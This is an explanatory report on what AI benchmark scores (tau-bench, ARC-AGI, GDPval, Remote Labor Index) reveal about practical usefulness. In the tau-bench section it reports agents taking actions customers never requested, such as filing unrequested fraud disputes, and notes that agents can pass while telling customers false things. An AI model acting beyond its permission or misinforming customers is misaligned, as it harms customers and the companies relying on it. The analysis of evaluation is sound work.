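A company could test whether a higher-scoring model speeds up its own work by randomly assigning two models to developers and timing both routine fixes and harder, open-ended problems. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several pairs of models, some with similar benchmark scores and some with very different ones, to learn whether the gap in scores predicts the time saved.

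## Does a high tau-bench score mean a dependable customer-service agent?

A high tau-bench score is fairly good evidence that an agent can follow a written policy and use a company's software while talking to a cooperative customer. It is weaker evidence that the agent will do so every time, or with real people. Tau-bench (or τ-bench) comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Later versions of the benchmark add technical support, banking and phone calls.

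### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. One model acts as the service agent, with a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. In one airline task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.

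When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the final state that the task's author marked as correct. If the customer needed a fact, such as a refund amount, the program also searches the agent's messages for it. The agent scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

To pass, an agent has to actually make the booking, not just sound helpful. The database comparison also catches actions that nobody requested. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, about a later version of the test, describes agents that take the right actions, then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. But an agent that tells a customer something false can still pass if the database is right and the required facts appear somewhere in its messages.

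### The chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has ten possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeeded in six of them. Its pass^2 on that task is therefore 60%.

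Two agents with the same ordinary score can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If customers' requests resembled the tasks, both agents would fail 20 customers in every 100, so a pass^8 of 17% does not mean that 83% of customers get bad service. The company can find out which requests agent B gets wrong and send those to its staff, but agent A may fail on any request, including one it handled correctly an hour earlier. However, a customer who calls back after a failure will probably succeed with agent A, but will get the same failure from agent B.

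GPT-4o, one of the best models when tau-bench came out, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of solving the same retail task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. Newer models are more consistent. On Sierra's banking test, GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%, while GPT-5.5 had 37.4% and 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that a model that solved a task once would also solve it on three more attempts. That chance was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5.

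Measuring consistency can also change which model ranks first. On CAR-bench, a similar test for in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on single attempts, 68% to 67%. On pass^3, which requires all three attempts at a task to succeed, it trailed 53% to 58%.

### Newer versions and current scores

Sierra released τ²-Bench in June 2025. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that only the agent could use tools in the original test, but the customer can use them too in the new telecom tasks, so the agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on their own phone. These tasks no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom* lists three models between 98.8% and 99.1%, led by a small model, JT-35B-Flash.

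τ³-Bench followed in March 2026 with a harder set of tasks, τ³-Banking. The agent no longer receives one short policy. It has to search 698 documents about a bank's products and procedures, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. An average task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 uses of tools. Even when Sierra gave the agent the right documents, the best score at launch was only about 40%, so finding the information was just part of the difficulty.

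Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. The list may lack some newer models, because in September 2026 the company replaced τ³-Banking in its Intelligence Index with AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows.

AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, so its scores overstate how useful an agent is to a company that needs finished work. An agent that cancelled a customer's order but did not issue the refund would get partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but Artificial Analysis reports that it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows.

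Phone calls are harder for agents than text chats. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement reports that text agents solved about 85% of tasks if they were the kind that reason before answering, and about 54% if they were not. Voice agents solved 31–51% with clean sound, and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many failed at the start of the call because they misheard a name or an email address and could not confirm the customer's identity. Barres, who led the work on τ²-Bench, says that by May 2026 voice agents had closed most of the gap with the non-reasoning text agents. Even so, a text score is not a reliable guide for a company that wants an agent for its phone line.

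### Faults in the tasks and the grading

Some of the original airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask for a ticket change that the policy does not allow, and the agent should refuse. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty messages. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, fewer of which call for a refusal.

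Measuring consistency does not fix this fault. The empty agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 on the airline tasks is also 38%, while GPT-4o's can't be higher than 35%. Real service agents have to refuse some requests, so the tasks are reasonable, but the grader gives the same score to an agent that explains the rule and one that ignores the customer.

Many of the reference answers were also wrong. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard from the Princeton team behind HAL, describes several kinds of error. Some reference answers had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight it was not allowed to cancel. A few tasks required actions on dates that had already passed.

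Graders can also reject a solution that the task's author did not foresee. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it gave an example from τ²-Bench. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids, and the reference answer was to refuse. The model found that the policy allowed it to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights, but the grader marked this as a failure. A fair grader would have accepted the solution because the written policy allows it. Some airlines would be glad to help the customer and sell an upgrade, but others would see a loophole and might want to rewrite the policy.

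The Princeton team now uses only the 26 airline tasks in which the audit found no errors. The best agent scores 83.1% on them, compared with a best score of 56% on *TAU-bench Airline*, the team's older leaderboard with all 50 tasks. The two leaderboards cover different models, so the corrections explain only part of the difference. But the same models also scored substantially higher on the corrected set than on the full set. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, warn that readers need to separate real gains in ability from the effects of such corrections.

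The corrected set is small. At a score of about 83%, 26 tasks give a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and running each task five times does little to reduce the part that comes from the choice of tasks. The second- and third-placed agents scored 78.5% and 80.8%, too close to the leader to establish an order. (The table ranks agents by a combined reliability score, not by accuracy.)

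Sierra instead repaired the tasks. τ³-Bench includes corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an Amazon project called τ²-Bench Verified, and several came from Anthropic. Scores from before and after the repairs are not comparable, even for the same domain.

The harness can also affect the score. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed all results from one harness because its prompt contained examples from the test. Among the remaining results on the airline leaderboard, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting scored 56% in one harness and 18% in another.

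### Simulated customers and real people

A model that plays a customer tends to be polite, patient and well prepared. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this "benevolence bias" and cites several attempts to build simulated customers who insist, manipulate or lie. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in tau-bench with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 original tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

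Differences in how people and simulated customers wrote may explain this. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. They were polite in 15% of turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. A person might ask for help with a return and wait for questions, while a simulated customer often gave a name, email address and order number at once, leaving the agent less to find out. When something went wrong, people complained more, while simulated customers calmly tried another approach.

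Making the simulation more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues rated each simulator out of 100 on how closely it resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall rating fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and their verdicts were almost unrelated to the grader's. Of the conversations the grader marked as failures, participants rated 70.6% as successes. Of those it marked as successes, they rated 33% as failures or only partial successes. If these shares hold for all the conversations with people, participants and grader disagreed about nearly half of them. Their overall success rates were still close, roughly 68% for participants and 64% for the grader, because the disagreements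 in each direction nearly cancelled out.

Neither the customer's judgment nor the grader's is fully reliable. A customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied even though the agent changed the wrong booking or granted a refund that the policy forbids. The grader can also be wrong, because the study used the uncorrected tasks. A company that cares about both correct records and satisfied customers would need to measure them separately.

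In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a shop's customer-service agent, changing only the model that played the customer. Its score ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two published scores for the same agent could therefore differ by nearly nine points because the testers used different models to play the customer.

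The researchers then selected 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks GPT-4o had never solved in five simulated runs to tasks it had solved every time. The selection was designed so that GPT-4o averaged 50% with simulated customers. With American participants, it averaged 45.2%. The simulated scores were too high at some levels and too low at others. GPT-4o succeeded with 39.0% of people on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs, but with 30.8% on tasks it had never solved in simulation. Some of the second gap is probably chance, because a model with a 30% chance of solving a task will still fail five times in a row about one time in six.

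The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older African American Vernacular English group had only 22 participants. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant. A company whose customers speak in many different ways would not see such gaps in a single score from a simulated customer.

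These studies provide good evidence that simulated customers produce inaccurate scores, but little evidence about whether they rank agents correctly. Each study used one main agent, and others may cope better or worse with vague or angry customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check the ranking.

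### Other kinds of reliability

An agent can be unreliable in ways that pass^k does not measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A system should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with small changes (robustness), predict when it is likely to fail (predictability) and avoid serious harm when it fails (safety). They divided these into twelve measures and tested 15 models on the 26 corrected airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

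They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, renamed parts of the tools and made some tools fail. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails gives 1, and one it solves half the time gives 0. Agent A from the earlier example would score 0.36, and agent B would score 1.

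Unlike pass^k, this measure gives full credit for consistent failure. In the Princeton table, one agent solved only 32.1% of the airline tasks but scored 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while another solved 78.5% and scored 0.50. The first agent would be a poor choice for almost any service desk despite its higher consistency score, so a buyer should read the measure together with accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Reliability rose more slowly partly because of how they built the overall score. One-third of it is robustness, on which every agent in the Princeton table already scored at least 0.85 out of 1, so that part had little room to rise. The results on individual measures are more useful to a buyer. Recent models broke fewer rules and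 estimated their own success rates more accurately, but their outcomes still varied from run to run. Some models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request, and the most affected agent in the table kept only 74% of its accuracy.

An agent's confidence matters in customer service because the agent can pass a customer to a person when its confidence is low. The best airline agent estimated its overall success rate well, scoring 0.93 out of 1, but was much worse at telling its successes from its failures. When one success was compared with one failure, the agent had been more confident about the success only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such an agent may correctly report that it solves about four-fifths of requests even though it cannot reliably identify which customers to hand over.

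Tau-bench scores also don't reflect how serious a mistake is. A refund that is $5 too high, one that is $5,000 too high and a polite failure to find the booking all score zero. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund. Tau-bench resets the database before the next task, so no mistake has lasting consequences. A real airline would pay out the wrong refund, and a passenger whose booking was wrongly cancelled might not be able to get another seat.

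A working service desk also has more rules than the original tau-bench, and its rules change. Staff deal with customers who have called before, who are trying to commit fraud, or who want several things at once. τ³-Banking includes some of these difficulties, and agents score lower on it, which suggests that the difficulties matter. But none of these studies compares tau-bench scores with results from a working service desk, such as the share of customers who have to call again or the money lost to wrong refunds, so nobody can yet say how many fewer complaints to expect from an agent that scores ten points higher.

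An agent needs to be more dependable when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. An employee who approves the refunds it drafts can stop many of the wrong ones. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month by itself, about 1,000 will go wrong, and the company may learn of them only when customers complain. Customers who received too much have little reason to do so.

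## What does an ARC-AGI score say about general ability?

ARC-AGI tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of puzzles it has not seen before. The best models now solve nearly all of them, including a set of interactive games on which leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. This is good evidence that they can learn unfamiliar rules in small, well-defined environments. It doesn't establish that they can learn every job a person can, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, doesn't claim it does.

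### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on the newest version. By this definition, playing Go well is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough practice games. If one person plays a new card game well after three hands and another needs 300, the first learned far more efficiently, even though both end up equally skilled.

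A test of learning also must not reward prior knowledge. Chollet's puzzles therefore require only ideas that people grasp very early in life, for example that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and one thing can be inside another.

In a simple puzzle, the first example might show a black grid with the blue outline of a square, four cells to a side. In the matching output, the four cells inside the outline are yellow. The second example has two outlines, one with a gap, and only the unbroken one turns yellow inside. This rules out "fill every outline", which was a reasonable guess after the first example. The test grid has three outlines, one with a gap, so the solver should fill the two closed shapes and change nothing else.

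Real puzzles use up to ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. ARC Prize stores each grid as lists of numbers, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

### Three versions and their human baselines

People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one solved it in 99% of cases. A model that scored 80% on the evaluation puzzles would beat the average worker but still fail many that somebody in a group of ten could solve.

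ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts. People averaged 66% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize also holds out two sets of 120 puzzles each. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, and keeps the fully private set for a contest whose entries run offline.

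ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. ARC Prize published 25 games and held back 110, half of them semi-private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

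The scoring rule for each level is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player, which let one lucky run distort it. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. A small bonus rewards an AI that beats the baseline, but no game can score above 100%.

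Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels in twice the baseline number of moves scores only 25%, although it worked out more of the game. A low total can therefore mean that an agent failed to understand the games or that it understood them slowly.

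ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people in ten finished each one. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that ARC Prize chose its measures to guarantee a high human score and punish anything below it. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which gives some support to this complaint.

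### The scores in late 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the best score for each model or family of models. It does not state which harness was used, so the table below adds the standard-harness scores for ARC-AGI-3, three of which come from the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model or family | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
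| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Top scores on all three versions are close to the maximum, at least in the more favourable harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it slightly in the other, so which model ranks first depends on the harness.

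ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the semi-private puzzles it sends to their models. It normally tests only commercial services that earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a product with many customers is less likely to be tuned for one benchmark. Each score comes from a single run. AI laboratories are among ARC Prize's donors, but its policy gives them no access to the held-out puzzles and no control over publication. A separate community leaderboard accepts results that ARC Prize has not verified.

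### The o3 result and the cost of a score

For almost five years, language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two settings on the 100 semi-private puzzles:

| Attempts sampled per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
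|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing and solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of roughly $38,000 for each extra one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The preview's costs are estimates because it never had a public price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) had earlier estimated $200 per puzzle for the smaller setting and $20,000 for the larger one.

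ARC Prize began requiring results to include cost because o3's score depended heavily on the budget. Reporting cost also fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, in which a system that needs fewer resources to learn the same thing is more intelligent.

Customers never got the system that earned these scores. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles and gave it more computing power than the released version could use. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. It scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, as reported that month in the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

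Cost per task can still surprise a buyer. In the standard harness, ARC Prize spent $26,098 testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its highest reasoning setting. The medium setting cost more, at $48,090, and scored 24 points lower. Both tests cost far more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

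### When a low score understates ability

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders traced much of the problem to the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

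They turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found the same effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, the harness that includes such features.

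The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. But OpenAI's score came from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets differed by more than five points in the same harness, so the comparison can't establish which model is better.

Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them along with the cost, but that a harness built for the benchmark is not. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. That is a reasonable demand, but the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter is closer to the conditions under which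 people set the baseline.

The input format may also put models at a disadvantage, because people see a coloured picture while a model gets a grid of numbers. ARC Prize responds to this concern with a test of Claude Opus 4.6. On one variant of a public game, the model scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that used the same kind of input, so it could evidently get what it needed from the numbers. However, the Duke harness let the model run Python code on the record of past frames, and the code may have helped it find objects. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness, so neither the harness nor the format explains every failure.

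### When a high score overstates ability

Heavy search can solve puzzles without much understanding. The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet thought o3's result was different, because no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to the same score. ARC-AGI-3 penalizes blind search by counting moves, but it doesn't count the reasoning before them. A model can therefore consider a thousand plans before each move without losing points, and the extra reasoning will show up only in the cost of running it.

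Training on similar puzzles is harder to detect. A developer can have a model generate and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, a held-out test set may contain little that is new to the model, even if nobody has leaked it. ARC Prize believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the right colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The format was clearly in the model's training data, although this does not show how much it raised the score.

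Small specialised systems give a better idea of how far puzzle training can raise a score. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0, a general-purpose model released in October 2026, scored 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A model as small as the first would be useless for most office work, so a buyer who relied on these scores would pick the wrong one.

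Engineers can also put their own understanding of the puzzles into the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% without any change to the models. The result is unverified and slightly inflated, because the team used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize itself has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean.

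In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. It ran an open model offline on limited hardware and did not train on the test games. Frieder credits the results to many separate design and training choices. The scores therefore measure the engineers' work as well as the model's ability.

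ARC Prize responded by making the held-out games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones and by keeping systems built for the benchmark off its main leaderboard. Replays also let outsiders see how a model plays. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This looks much more like learning the rules than lucky search, but practice on similar games may still have taught the model how to approach them.

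### Do ARC-AGI scores predict practical work?

ARC Prize claims that the first two versions of its benchmark had predictive power. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved while developers trained ever larger models, then jumped with o1 and o3, and widely used coding agents followed in 2025. ARC Prize said some of this at the time, calling o3 a breakthrough and telling readers to expect such abilities to compete with human work before long. But the claim rests on one episode, and it concerns when models in general would become more useful, so it gives a buyer little help in choosing between two of them.

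A proper test would compare ARC-AGI scores with results at work for many models of about the same age. Comparisons with the other benchmarks in earlier sections are a weak substitute, and they point in different directions:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were less than a point apart on SWE-bench Verified, but ARC Prize's scores for them on ARC-AGI-2 were 61.3% and 90.4%. Someone who needed routine bug fixes might have rejected the DeepSeek model for no good reason.
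- GPT-6 Astra gained 55 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two models tied.
- On Pigott's larger coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 17 points. The GPT-6 family was also ahead on ARC-AGI-2, by 95% to 90%.

ARC-AGI scores may be only loosely connected to usefulness at work, because Chollet removed specialised knowledge from the puzzles so that they would measure learning, and most paid work depends on such knowledge. An accountant has to know the tax rules as well as be able to learn new ones. ARC-AGI could therefore be an excellent test of learning and still be a poor predictor of how well a model does office work. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that current models automate work best where their training covers the field and a program can check their answers.

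The foundation treats a puzzle that ordinary people can solve and AI cannot as evidence that AI still lacks something, but it does not treat solving every puzzle as proof of general intelligence. It wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. After GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, the foundation repeated that it was not claiming general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that the real world often lacks. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

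Companies and the press tend to leave these limits out. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9% but gave no result for GDPval, which tests paid professional tasks, although OpenAI's own definition of general intelligence refers to economic work, as EconoTimes pointed out. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done the same. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in under two months.

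## Do tests built from paid work come closer to usefulness?

Tests built from paid work come closer to usefulness than most public benchmarks, because they use tasks that people pay for and human experts usually judge the results. But these tests differ, mainly in what they count as success, and their results vary widely. In October 2025, the best model on one such test, GDPval, matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons. The best agent on another, the Remote Labor Index, completed 2.5% of the freelance projects.

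### GDPval: is the model's work as good as a professional's?

OpenAI built *GDPval* from work in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, it chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

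The full set has 1,320 tasks, but OpenAI's results come from the 220 it published, five for each occupation. Experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the products without being told who or what had made each one. Claude Opus 4.1 came first among seven models, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the professional's or better. A competitor's model coming first is some evidence against bias in the design of OpenAI's test. Newer models passed the human baseline soon after the benchmark's release, according to Epoch AI.

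That mark is lower than it sounds, because ties count as successes. If a model and a professional are equally good and graders call 20% of comparisons ties, each wins 40% and the model scores 60%. With that many ties, a score of 50% would mean that the professional won more often.

A model wins a comparison when an expert prefers its product to one professional's attempt, but both products might still need corrections before a client could use them. The expert may also prefer a product for its appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. A company that wants correct payroll figures might do better with GPT-5, even though it ranked lower. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

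Some losses were easy to prevent. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and view its files as images. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points. A buyer who writes such a prompt can get better work than the published score reflects.

Like a tau-bench score, a win rate doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. A professional's job is also more than a series of separate seven-hour tasks. *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, an essay in the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of a professor, who teaches, researches, writes, fills out annual reports and supports students. A model could win on the written parts of that job without doing the rest.

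*GDPval* excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. It also puts all the necessary context in the request, whereas employees often have to work out what their manager wants. When OpenAI removed some of the context, the models did worse.

### When a model does the grading

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which an AI grader compares the work of two models. The results become Elo ratings, which don't show how often a model matches a professional. A buyer who sees a "GDPval" score in a sales deck needs to know which version it came from.

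An AI grader is much faster and cheaper than an expert. OpenAI trained one for the 220 public tasks, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two human experts. That gap may matter more than its size suggests, because an AI grader can repeat the same mistake on every task, such as rewarding polished layout, while different experts' mistakes partly cancel out. OpenAI still recommends human grading and does not offer automated grades for every public task. Its agreement figures apply to its own grader and may not hold for the one in GDPval-AA.

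The choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting work by its share of GDP is a mistake, because the best models aren't worth their price for many jobs. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, built a test of 206 tasks in fields where it expects those models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for someone tracking the most advanced models, but an estate agency would learn little from the result. The averages also hide differences between fields. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

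### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the project?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 kinds of work. An agent had to deliver the whole project, and people then compared its product with the freelancer's and judged whether a client would accept it. When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%) and GPT-5 on four (1.7%). Poor quality was a problem in 45.6% of the failures, and missing or incomplete work in 35.7%.

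By mid-2026 the top score was 4.17%, or ten projects, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6 on the CoWork platform, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. An increase of four projects is too small to establish a trend. Several stronger models have come out since, so the best agents may now do considerably better.

Sehwag, one of the researchers behind the index, told HCAMag that agents can complete parts of a project but can rarely complete all of it reliably. She gave the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. An expert comparing two designs on paper might still admire it.

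Simple arithmetic shows how a capable agent can score so low. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. If the parts are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

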